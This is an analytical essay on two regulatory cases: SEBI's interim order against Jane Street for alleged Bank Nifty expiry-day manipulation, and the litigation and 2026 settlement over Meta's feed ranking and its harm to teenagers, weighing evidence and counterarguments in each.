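Bank Nifty is an index of the share prices of 12 Indian banks, weighted by market value. An option on the index pays out according to where the index stands on a fixed expiry day. A call with a "strike" of 47,000 pays one rupee for every point the index finishes above 47,000, and a put with the same strike pays one rupee for every point below. So people who expect a fall buy puts or sell calls.

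Options are cheap just before they expire. In an example SEBI gives, one rupee spent on options a day before expiry gains or loses as much as 100 rupees' worth of shares. This attracts small traders. On January 17, 2024, an expiry day, about 1.6 million people and firms traded Bank Nifty options, while only 4,675 traded shares in all three of the index's top banks. Converted into equivalent amounts of shares, options trading was 353 times as large as trading in the bank shares. Because share prices determine what the options pay out, a firm able to move bank share prices could make far more on options than it cost to move them.

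The link between the markets also makes honest arbitrage possible: buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. SEBI's order, reproduced in full in the National Stock Exchange of India's circular *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), lists option prices for the start of that day. After one minute of trading, a 47,000 call cost 479.90 rupees and a 47,000 put cost 144.90. A trader who sold the call and bought the put collected 335 rupees and had, in effect, sold the index at 47,335. At the bank shares' prices, the index was worth only 46,814. Anyone who bought the shares and sold the index through options at those prices locked in a gain of 521 points, before costs, wherever the index finished.

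| Index at the close | Result on the options | Result on the shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46,064 | +1,271 | −750 | +521 |
| 48,000 | −665 | +1,186 | +521 |

The index finished at 46,064 that day, so an arbitrageur would have lost money on the shares and made more than that on the options. SEBI says a manipulator would have done the same.

### January 17, 2024

The index opened more than 3% down, at 46,574, after HDFC Bank published disappointing results. Between 9:15 and 11:47, Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees of bank shares and futures (contracts to buy shares later at an agreed price). It was by far the largest net buyer. It accounted for 15% to 25% of all trading in each bank stock it bought except HDFC.

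Over the same period, Jane Street sold calls and bought puts. By 11:47 its bet against the index had grown by the equivalent of 321 billion rupees of shares, more than seven times what it had spent on shares and futures. The mismatch was greatest in the first eight minutes, when it bought 5.7 billion rupees of the six largest banks' shares and futures and added 87.5 billion to its bet against the index. The index rose by about 600 points in those minutes, which let Jane Street sell calls for more and buy puts for less.

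The firm began to sell at 11:49. By the close it had sold 53.7 billion rupees of shares and futures, more than it had bought, and was again the largest net trader on its side of the market. A 47,000 put that had cost about 122 rupees at 9:22 was worth about 936, and a 47,000 call that had sold for about 308 was worth less than one rupee.

| | Bank shares and futures | Bank Nifty options |
|---|---|---|
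| 9:15 to 11:47 | Bought 43.7 billion rupees | Added 321 billion to its bet on a fall |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold 53.7 billion rupees | Closed some positions and let the rest expire |
| Result for the day | Loss of 0.6 billion | Gain of 7.3 billion |

SEBI found the same two-stage pattern on 14 other expiry days. On three more, it alleged a different strategy, which it called "extended marking the close." The options settle at a value based on average share prices over the last half hour, and SEBI alleged that Jane Street traded heavily near the end of the day to shift that average. On July 10, 2024, for example, the firm sold 28 billion rupees of bank shares and futures in the final hour while holding a bet against the index worth 442 billion rupees by the close.

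### Arbitrage or manipulation

According to SEBI, Jane Street bought bank shares in the morning to hold the index up, so that people who priced their options by the index would pay too much for calls and accept too little for puts. On this account, the firm knew it would sell the shares later and that the index would probably drop when it did, and it accepted a loss on the shares in order to profit on the options. Over the 18 days, by SEBI's count, Jane Street lost about 2 billion rupees on bank shares and futures and made 44.7 billion on the options.

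Jane Street told SEBI in August 2024 that its trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta." Delta is how much an options position gains or loses as the index moves, and a firm can offset it by buying or selling shares. Jane Street has since described the trades as conventional index arbitrage, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the firm's lawyer, Darius Khambata, told an appeal tribunal that bank shares had risen while the firm was selling them. If prices moved regardless of its trades, Jane Street is unlikely to have been controlling them.

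The arbitrage reading explains much of the trading. The price gap was real, and it gave a firm reason to buy shares while betting on a fall. Once the options expired, the shares had nothing left to offset, so the firm would sell them. SEBI repeatedly argued that the share trades had no economic rationale on their own, but that argument is weak because neither half of an arbitrage makes sense on its own.

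But arbitrage can't account for most of the money. An arbitrageur buys about as much as it sells, and Jane Street's options bet against the index grew by seven times the value of the shares and futures it bought. Even if it had bought all 43.7 billion rupees of them at the widest price gap, about 1.1%, it would have locked in roughly half a billion rupees. It made 6.7 billion after its losses on the shares. Nearly all of that came from holding its very large options bet while the index fell.

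The timing doesn't fit very well either. In the prices SEBI lists, the gap shrank from 521 points after one minute to about 100 after three and about 10 after eight. Jane Street kept buying shares and enlarging its bet for more than two hours afterward. SEBI's list of option prices stops at 9:22, so the gap may have reopened later in the morning.

All this suggests that Jane Street was doing something besides arbitrage, but the other activity need not have been manipulation. Betting on a fall is legal, and that morning's bad bank results were a plausible reason to do it. *More than arb*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net, cites a source who said that the firm ran parallel strategies, and suggests that this combination may have led to the accusations. One program might have bought shares to exploit the gap while another independently bet on a fall, and the combined trades would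 look much as SEBI describes. This would be a poor defense, though, if the firm knew that the first program's purchases were improving the second one's prices.

### Why the trades may not settle it

To show manipulation, SEBI needs to know what the index would have done if Jane Street hadn't traded, and a list of trades can't show that. ICICI Bank shares fell by 6.45 rupees that morning while Jane Street was buying them. Jane Street can argue that its purchases therefore didn't control the price, while SEBI can argue that the price would have fallen further without them.

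SEBI tried to measure Jane Street's effect on prices by comparing the price of each trade with the price of the one before and adding up the differences. For ICICI Bank, Jane Street's purchases added 1,653 rupees by this method and everyone else's trades took away 1,659, although the share cost less than 1,010 rupees all morning. For the whole index, Jane Street's contribution came to about 49,000 points, more than the index itself, which would mean the index would have been below zero without the firm. When Jane Street bought above the last price, the price rose slightly, and the next sale brought it back down. The method attributes all these rises to Jane Street and all the falls to other traders. The figures are good evidence that Jane Street was willing to pay more than the last price, but they don't measure how far it moved the index.

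That eagerness still needs explaining, because large buyers usually try not to drive up the price they pay. An arbitrageur might hurry to buy in the first few minutes, before rivals close the price gap, but has less reason to hurry at eleven o'clock.

The final-hour trading on July 10, 2024, looks worse for Jane Street at first, because selling shares while betting on a fall enlarges the bet. For each bank whose futures it sold, Jane Street accounted for more than 35% of that hour's trading in them. Selling at that time can be innocent, because a firm that spreads its sales over the last half hour gets roughly the average price at which its options settle. SEBI wrote that the index dropped sharply, but in its tables the Bank Nifty future rose from 52,283 when Jane Street began selling it to 52,312 when it finished. Futures on eight of the eleven banks also rose over the period in which Jane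 Street sold them. This supports Khambata's point, although the prices might have risen further without the sales.

SEBI's choice of days is another difficulty, because it took 17 of its 18 days from the 30 on which Jane Street had made the most money from Bank Nifty options. A firm that often bets on a fall will make the most on days when the index falls, and on those days it will look as though the firm caused the fall. SEBI said that profits are not evidence of wrongdoing and that it relied on trading patterns, but it found those patterns on days it had selected mostly for their high profits.

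The firm's less profitable expiry days would be a fairer test. Share purchases that tracked the price gap, whatever bet Jane Street held in options, would support the arbitrage explanation, while heavy purchases on days with no gap would support SEBI's. The most direct evidence would be in Jane Street's code and its staff's messages. An arbitrage program should limit its own effect on share prices because that effect is a cost, whereas a manipulative one would use it to make a profit. A program told only to maximize profit across both markets might end up manipulating prices without anybody intending it, and to its managers this would look like a successful strategy.

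### How SEBI found out

SEBI learned of the strategy because Jane Street sued a rival, Millennium Management, for allegedly using its trading strategies without permission. In April 2024, press reports of the case revealed that the strategies involved Indian options. SEBI began an analysis that month, and in July it asked the National Stock Exchange to examine Jane Street's trading. SEBI officials met Jane Street in August, and the exchange delivered its report on November 13.

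The exchange's conclusion is disputed. SEBI's chronology gives only the date of the exchange's report. *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reports that Jane Street told the tribunal the exchange had found no evidence of manipulation, and that a December report by SEBI's own surveillance department had found none either. Both reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, a period that includes January 17. SEBI said it set up a new team in December 2024 after unusual price swings on expiry days and the discovery that a few traders were running exceptionally large risks. Jane Street says a complaint prompted the new team, and it wants to see the complaint.

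On February 4, 2025, the team reported that Jane Street appeared to be breaking the rules. Two days later, on SEBI's instructions, the exchange wrote to Jane Street that its trading appeared "fraudulent and manipulative" and advised it to avoid large positions, stop trading in that pattern and report daily. Jane Street replied twice that month and, according to SEBI, promised to follow the rules.

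SEBI alleges that Jane Street then did it again on three expiry days in May, using the Nifty 50, a broader index. On May 15 it bought about 74 billion rupees of futures in the last two hours of trading, while its options position swung from a bet on a fall to a 383-billion-rupee bet on a rise. It bought no shares that afternoon, which SEBI took as an attempt to look compliant, though the letter had warned about futures too.

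### A halt before the verdict

SEBI issued its interim order without first hearing Jane Street. Indian law allows this if the regulator can show that there is an apparent case, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and that the harm from waiting would outweigh the harm from acting at once. SEBI argued that small investors would keep losing money and that Jane Street, whose managers were abroad, could take its profits out of India before an investigation ended.

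The order froze the four Jane Street companies' accounts and barred them from trading, but both measures would lapse once the companies had put 48.4 billion rupees, the whole alleged gain, into an account that SEBI controlled. The deposit equaled about 13% of what the firm had made in India between January 2023 and March 2025. SEBI also told Jane Street to stop using the trading patterns described in the order and told the exchanges to watch for them, and these instructions outlasted the ban. SEBI let the deposit end the ban partly because the investigation might take a long time, and the damage from a long ban could not be undone if Jane Street was cleared.

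Jane Street paid, and the ban ended on July 18, after 15 days. But Deccan Chronicle reported that the firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026, so in practice the halt has lasted over a year.

The order also shifted the burden of proof. SEBI's counsel told the tribunal that Jane Street had to explain its trades, and that the order would "probably be vacated" if it could satisfy SEBI. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reported that Jane Street had filed no reply to the order by October 6, 2026. Its appeal is about access to SEBI's correspondence with the exchange, the surveillance department's report and complete trading logs, rather than the order itself. According to Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026), SEBI says it has handed over 10 gigabytes of data and left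 out only the names of the people on the other side of the trades. It considers the names irrelevant because it has not accused anyone of colluding with Jane Street.

SEBI's counsel, Gaurav Joshi, called the requests "absurd" and accused the firm of stalling. Some do seem excessive, such as the request for drafts of official documents. But if SEBI's own staff examined the same trades in the two earlier reports and found nothing wrong, Jane Street has good reason to want their reasoning. The tribunal reserved its decision on October 21, 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026), and appears not to have ruled by early December.

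### Whether prestige bought Jane Street time

The earliest trades that SEBI alleges were manipulative took place on August 31, 2023, and SEBI barred the firm 22 months later. For the first seven of those months, there is no sign that any official suspected Jane Street. Six of the 18 days fell between May and July 2024, after SEBI had begun its analysis, and Jane Street made 14.4 billion rupees from Bank Nifty options on those six days. For the rest of 2024, the dispute over whether Jane Street had caused harm explains the delay better than the firm's legitimacy does, at least if Jane Street is right about the two reports.

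The five months after February 2025 are harder to explain that way. SEBI now believed the trading was probably fraudulent and had the power to issue an interim order, but it chose to have the exchange send a letter instead. The alleged gains of 3.7 billion rupees in May came after that letter. When SEBI finally acted, it wrote that Jane Street, unlike most foreign investors, was "not a good faith actor that can be, or deserves to be, trusted." This implies that SEBI had trusted the firm until it ignored the letter, which fits fairly well with Meyer and Rowan's account of organizations that avoid inspection by presuming good faith. However, regulators normally warn a firm before banning it, and SEBI's team had not finished its detailed examination in February.

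A more recent case gives some idea of how SEBI treats little-known firms. On September 16, 2026, it issued a similar order against two related companies, Prrsaar Sampada and Chaubara Eats, which The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) described as little-known brokerages. SEBI alleged that they had used futures to distort smaller companies' share prices and profited from options on the same shares.

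| | Jane Street | Prrsaar Sampada and Chaubara Eats |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest alleged trades | August 2023 | December 2025 |
| What prompted the inquiry | Press reports of a lawsuit | Surveillance alerts |
| First questions to the firm | August 2024 | February 2026 |
| Interim order | July 2025 | September 2026 |
| Alleged gains | 48.4 billion rupees | 0.28 billion rupees |
| Length of the ban | Until it paid the deposit | Until they pay, and from share derivatives until the investigation ends |

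SEBI issued its order against Jane Street more than ten months after it first asked questions, compared with about seven months for the small firms. The difference is not large, given how much more Jane Street traded. Prrsaar also stopped trading for itself after the exchange questioned it in February and March, whereas Jane Street, according to SEBI, continued after a formal warning.

The alerts are more suggestive. They flagged Prrsaar because it was making unusually large profits on options while losing money on futures in the same shares. Jane Street had a similar imbalance on a far larger scale, making 433 billion rupees on index options and losing 72 billion on share futures over 27 months. Yet the firm came to SEBI's attention only through a lawsuit in New York. Officials may have assumed that a famous firm would naturally make a lot of money, or they may have learned what to look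 for from the Jane Street case, which came before Prrsaar's. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

Dividing its trading among several companies may also have helped Jane Street. India doesn't allow foreign portfolio investors to buy and sell the same shares within a day. The firm's Indian subsidiary did this same-day trading, while its Singapore and Hong Kong companies held large positions in futures and options. SEBI said this got around the rule without specifically breaking it. An official who checked one company at a time would have found each acting within its permissions, and the alleged manipulation appears only when their trades are combined. This is an example of the permission route, though any foreign firm that could afford an Indian subsidiary would have had the same advantage.

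SEBI nevertheless stopped one of the world's best-known trading firms without a hearing and long before proving its case. Jane Street's standing may even have made this easier, because it had accounts that banks could freeze and enough money to deposit half a billion dollars within two weeks.

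## Meta's feed ranking and the harm to young users

India's regulator stopped Jane Street before proving that its trading had hurt anyone, but restrictions on Facebook and Instagram came years after the evidence of harm. By 2019, staff at Meta, which owns both apps, were reporting harm linked to the posts its software selected for people. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked much of their research in 2021. In August 2026 Meta agreed with most US states to limit teenagers' time on the apps, but the software that selects the posts stays on by default.

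Meta denies that it tried to addict children. It says its research found no clear link between teenagers' social media use and poor well-being, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in landmark trial*.

### How a feed ranks posts

A Facebook user may have hundreds of unseen posts from friends, groups and strangers. For each one, the software estimates how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each estimate by a weight that Meta has chosen for that action, then adds up the results:

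*score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ*

Each *p* is the probability of one action and each *w* is its weight. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Instagram works in much the same way. Adam Mosseri, who runs it, wrote in 2021 that for the main feed the company looks most closely at how likely someone is to pause on a post, comment on it, like it, save it or tap on the profile photo.

In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed-ranking weights to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions." Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of *The Wall Street Journal* later used internal documents to report how many points each interaction earned. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment earned 30. Facebook adjusted the points for how closely the two people interacting were connected. The table leaves out that adjustment and scores two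 invented posts, a photo of a friend's new puppy and a claim that the town council is about to close the swimming pool.

| Action | Weight | Puppy: probability | Puppy: points | Pool: probability | Pool: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 6% | 0.30 | 12% | 0.60 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 5% | 1.50 |
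| Score | | | 1.15 | | 2.50 |

The user is five times as likely to like the puppy post, but the pool post scores more than twice as high. Most of its score comes from a one-in-twenty chance of a substantial comment. The formula doesn't account for whether that comment is friendly, whether the council really plans to close the pool, or whether the user will be glad to have seen the post.

The score is a proxy measure, and Facebook had a respectable reason for choosing it. Its researchers believed that talking with friends was better for people than scrolling in silence. Comments are a sign that people are talking, but they are also a sign of quarreling.

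### What staff found, and what became of their proposals

Hagey and Horwitz reported that European political parties had told Facebook they were posting more attacks because attacks now reached more people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80%. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, as Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in *The Washington Post*.

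Facebook did act on some of this, reducing the weight of the angry reaction in stages and setting it to zero in September 2020. According to Merrill and Oremus, users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. But the change was modest. Even if every reaction to the pool post were angry, a zero weight would lower its score from 2.50 to 1.90, which is still higher than the puppy post's score.

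A more ambitious proposal fared worse. The ranking boosted posts that seemed likely to be reshared in long chains, and staff had removed the boost for political and health topics. In 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed removing it more widely. She told colleagues afterward that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to testing the idea but would not adopt it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, the measure whose side effects the proposal was meant to reduce.

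Most of this research concerned adults and politics. According to the best-known slide about teenagers, from 2019, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, struggling girls more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. In 2026, a lawyer for California read jurors a line from another internal document, "Teens are hooked despite how it makes them feel." *US: Meta accused of hiding evidence that Instagram is addictive to teenagers*, in Scottish Legal News, reports the quotation and describes a 2019 survey of 2,500 teenagers who were well aware that Instagram could be bad for them. These documents record what teenagers believed about the app, and people can be wrong about what makes them unhappy.

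In 2025 Horwitz, by then at Reuters, reported on a later internal study in which Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and examined what Instagram had shown them over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, posts that focused on body parts, judged people's figures or touched on disordered eating made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. Meta's researchers warned that the study could not establish whether the posts or the bad feelings came first. An unhappy teenager may linger on such posts, and a ranking that predicts lingering will then supply more of them. In that case the feed would have worsened unhappiness that was already there.

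According to the states' 2023 complaint against Meta, Margaret Gould Stewart, a design executive, wanted to ban camera filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and several other senior staff supported her. She had some expert opinion to support the ban, but no proof of harm. Zuckerberg rejected it in April 2020, writing that there was demand for the filters and that he had seen "no data" showing harm. Stewart put on record that she thought this was the wrong decision, given the risks.

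Plaintiffs' lawyers say that in 2020 Instagram's growth team estimated the app would lose 1.5 million teenage users a year if it made teenagers' accounts private by default. Instagram introduced that default for new users under 16 in 2021, and for all teenagers in 2024.

Meta sometimes adopted a safety feature in a form that few people used. In December 2021 it launched "Take a Break," an optional setting that urges users to close Instagram after a set time. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote then that more than 90% of the teenagers who switched it on in early tests had kept it on. At trial in 2026, he acknowledged that only a low single-digit percentage of teenagers used it before Instagram made it the default in September 2024. He said that most teenagers didn't want the feature and that Instagram had pushed ahead anyway.

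He also testified that after Haugen's leak, Instagram moved sensitive research on teenagers to a single team and reduced other employees' access to it. Companies often tighten security after a leak, but in Perez's terms, this left fewer people with the standing to raise an alarm just as the public was becoming more suspicious.

### The study in which people stopped using Facebook

In 2020 Meta's researchers and the survey company Nielsen tried to measure harm more directly by having people give up Facebook, in a study called Project Mercury. Lawyers for school districts and other plaintiffs described the study in a filing that became public in November 2025, and Horwitz reported on it for Reuters. People who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others.

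Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. According to the filing, the company explained internally that "the existing media narrative" about Facebook had influenced the participants. Some staff disagreed. One wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another worried that keeping quiet would look like what tobacco companies did over cigarettes. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the study used a flawed method and found only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

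Stone had a point, because people who give up an app know they have done so and may report what they expect to feel. An experiment of this kind cannot hide the treatment from participants the way a drug trial can. But this limitation is a reason to run a better study, and Meta was in a better position than anyone to run one.

An experiment run before the 2020 US election gives some idea of the size of the effect. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who reported it in 2025, paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults, to stay off the app, some for six weeks and others for only the first week. The six-week groups scored better on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. The Instagram effect seemed to be concentrated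 among women under 25, although the researchers treated that comparison as exploratory.

Both studies removed the whole app, including messages, friends' photos and time spent scrolling, so they can't show how much of the effect came from the ranking.

### Experiments that changed the ranking

To isolate the effect of the ranking, researchers have to leave people on the app and change only the order of the posts. Andrew Guess and colleagues did this with Meta's cooperation and published the results in *Science* in 2023. For three months around the 2020 election, they showed some of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users the newest posts first and left the rest with the usual ranking.

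People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and about a ninth less on Instagram. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Meta presented this as evidence that its algorithms do not cause polarization.

In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had introduced 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election to limit false claims about voting, and that many of them were in force for much of the experiment. They calculated that these changes had cut misinformation in the ranked feed by at least 24%. The comparison between the two groups is still valid, but the ranked feed was not Facebook's normal one, so the experiment does not show that ranking usually protects people from misinformation.

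Facebook made the emergency changes to its ranking for the whole country within days because executives thought the risk was high enough, and it later reversed many of them. It had the means and the authority to make similar changes to protect teenagers.

A 2026 study in *Nature* suggests another reason why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes. Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one made them more active and shifted some of their political views to the right, but switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not shift their views back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed afterward. If Facebook's feed works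 the same way, turning off the ranking in 2020 would not have revealed how it had already changed users' views.

In an experiment published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter users want what engagement ranking gives them. They showed 806 users the posts the algorithm had chosen for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest posts, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political ones. When the researchers reordered the posts by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but users also saw fewer posts that criticized their own side.

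Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues then showed that posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes affect how people feel about the opposing party. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, their browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people, using a language model to find these posts and moving them up for some people and down for others. Seeing fewer of them warmed people's feelings toward the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount. The extension worked without X's cooperation, so outsiders can now use this method to test a platform's ranking.

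These experiments show that ranking changes how long people stay and what they see, and that what they see can change how they feel. They don't show whether ranking harms teenagers, because every participant was an adult. They mostly measured political outcomes, and none followed participants long enough to detect an eating disorder. They also changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so they could miss effects that arise when a teenager's whole class is on Instagram. A small average effect could also hide serious harm to a minority, such as the 223 teenagers in Meta's survey.

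In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, though the committee did not conclude that social media was safe. The dispute over harm therefore explains part of the delay in restricting the feed, although Meta contributed to that dispute by ending Project Mercury.

### Two verdicts and a settlement

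On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about child exploitation on its apps. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive products that harmed a young woman, and awarded her $6 million (Techdirt, *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta*, 2026).

Meta's share of the Los Angeles award was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million, according to TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial*, and TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. New Mexico had asked its jury for $2 billion, Reason (2026) reported. In a second phase, a judge raised the total to $942 million and ordered changes to the apps.

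Neither verdict settles whether ranking harms teenagers. The Los Angeles jury considered recommendations together with endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, and it was deciding only one person's case. The New Mexico case was mostly about predators. Because damages did not require Meta to stop the feed, it ran as before while Meta contested the verdicts.

The states' much larger case went to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18. The states estimated the potential penalties at nearly $200 billion, and Meta estimated them at $1.4 trillion. Zuckerberg was due to testify. On August 26 Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing. It will pay about $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $5 billion more if its competitors accept similar terms.

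Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement that same day, after pressing the lawyers on its details at a hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Texas had made its own $1 billion deal, and New Mexico and Florida stayed out. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that individuals and school districts can still sue.

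PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) sets out the terms in detail. For users under 18 they amount to this:

| Feature | Default for teenagers | Exceptions and options |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across both apps | Messages and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count; a parent can relax the limit |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Messaging still works |
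| Pauses | After 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes in a day | Meta can redesign them |
| Notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and muted in school hours | Security alerts |
| Like counts | Hidden | A parent can restore them |
| Cosmetic surgery filters | Disabled | Fantasy and ordinary makeup effects |
| Personalized ranking | On | A teenager or parent can choose a chronological feed |
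| Autoplay | On | A teenager or parent can turn it off |
| Endless scrolling | On | None |

The ban on filters is close to what Stewart proposed in 2020. The time limits go well beyond anything Meta had imposed on teenagers before, and they apply automatically. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the chronological option, so nobody yet knows how teenagers will respond. An independent auditor will check compliance, but its full reports will be confidential.

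### The ranking stays on

A two-hour daily limit reduces the time a teenager spends on the feed but does not change what the ranking selects. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety manager who testified for the states, compared the limit to letting people smoke as many cigarettes as they can in two hours a day. "It doesn't make the cigarettes any safer," he said, as quoted in Information Age's *Meta settles social media addiction trial for $25bn* (2026).

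Meta must remind teenagers every 90 days that they can choose the chronological feed, unless they turn the reminders off. Few are likely to choose it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* cites internal Meta data showing that fewer than 2% of users adopted some optional safety tools, and fewer than 1% of young American users were under parental supervision. The low rate of parental supervision also matters for every setting in the table that depends on a parent.

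But making the chronological feed the default might not help much either. Meta has offered one in the European Union for years, as EU law requires, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute found no measurable evidence that young users there are happier or better off. Larry Magid, a safety advocate who has advised Meta, said he tried a chronological Facebook feed, found it boring and switched back (Sataua, 2026, *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*). Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University would rather let people choose the topics and accounts that guide their recommendations (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). The settlement does not require Meta to try this approach, which is close to the ranking by stated preference that Milli and colleagues tested.

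Meta says the limits will work only if other companies adopt them, because teenagers who are shut out of one app move to another. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app, its night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and both last ten years instead of five. The states could then receive the additional $5 billion, provided the competitors also pay enough. This gives the states a financial interest in regulating Meta's rivals. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) found no precedent for such an arrangement.

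TikTok has joined only in part, settling with one state, Alabama, in September 2026 as its trial there was about to begin. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) reported a two-hour limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and an optional non-personalized feed, much as in Meta's agreement. Keller considers TikTok's commitments weaker than Meta's. YouTube settled confidentially with one teenager in June, but as of early December there was no public report that YouTube or Snap had accepted the states' terms.

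### Whether ranking is speech

Some lawyers think the states should never have obtained these terms. In their view, a company that ranks posts is doing something similar to a newspaper editor who exercises freedom of the press by choosing front-page stories. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, cites a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about content give its feed "a particular expressive quality." He argues that the states used the threat of a ruinous judgment to get restrictions that no legislature could have passed. For example, a federal appeals court had already blocked a California law that hid like counts from minors. Teenagers who object to the settlement may have no way to challenge it, because it is formally a voluntary agreement.

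Mike Masnick, who edits Techdirt, disputes the reasoning behind the March verdicts. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs sued over the design of the apps instead. Masnick argues that nobody would be addicted to an Instagram that had the same scrolling, autoplay and recommendations but showed only videos of paint drying. He concludes that the harm must come from the content, and that a lawsuit over design is therefore a lawsuit over content. Every forum has to put its posts in some order, and he fears that small forums could not survive such litigation.

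The Los Angeles trial judge rejected this argument, ruling that the claims concerned product design and other matters that were not speech. The states also accused Meta of misleading the public about its products' safety, and a company can be liable for hiding a product's dangers whether or not the product is speech. California's lawyer told jurors that the company set out to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide" the harm (Fortune, 2026).

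Masnick's example shows that a feed needs interesting posts to be addictive, but not that the ranking adds nothing. A casino also needs gamblers who enjoy gambling, but the design of its slot machines still affects how long they stay. When Guess and colleagues changed only which posts the feed showed and in what order, people spent a fifth less time on Facebook.

The Supreme Court's decision is also less helpful to Meta than Kosseff suggests, because the more a feed ranks posts purely for engagement, the weaker its claim to be editing. The decision dealt with feeds that apply a platform's own standards about what is acceptable. In a footnote, the majority set aside feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online." Meta removes some posts because it disapproves of them and ranks the rest largely by predicted behavior, so its feeds combine the two. The appeals court that blocked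 the rule on like counts left most of the same law's limits on personalized feeds for minors in place, partly because not every such feed is necessarily expressive.

The objection's best point is the danger to small services. A jury can find a forum with a thousand users negligent under the same rule as Instagram, and the forum may go bankrupt defending itself before it wins. A statute could exempt small services, but it would face First Amendment challenges, which is one reason the states turned to lawsuits.

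### Meta and TikTok compared

Trust in Meta can't explain why the feed kept running after 2021. By then the company had been through the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal and Haugen's leak, and politicians of both parties were denouncing it. Deephouse and colleagues would call it a debated organization, and as they predict, it came under much closer scrutiny. Meta's executives refused changes that threatened engagement or addressed unproven harms, and the head of an obscure startup might have done the same. Section 230 and the First Amendment limited what officials could do, and both protect disreputable websites as much as respected ones.

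TikTok offers a rough test, because it had a similar feed and a Chinese parent company, ByteDance, that many American politicians distrusted. In April 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or have the app banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and TikTok was unavailable in the United States for about half a day before the incoming president promised not to enforce the law. Congress acted because China might misuse the app's data or feed, without publicly proving that it had. Meta's critics, by contrast, spent years trying to prove harm. This looks like strong evidence that a company's standing determines who bears the burden of proof.

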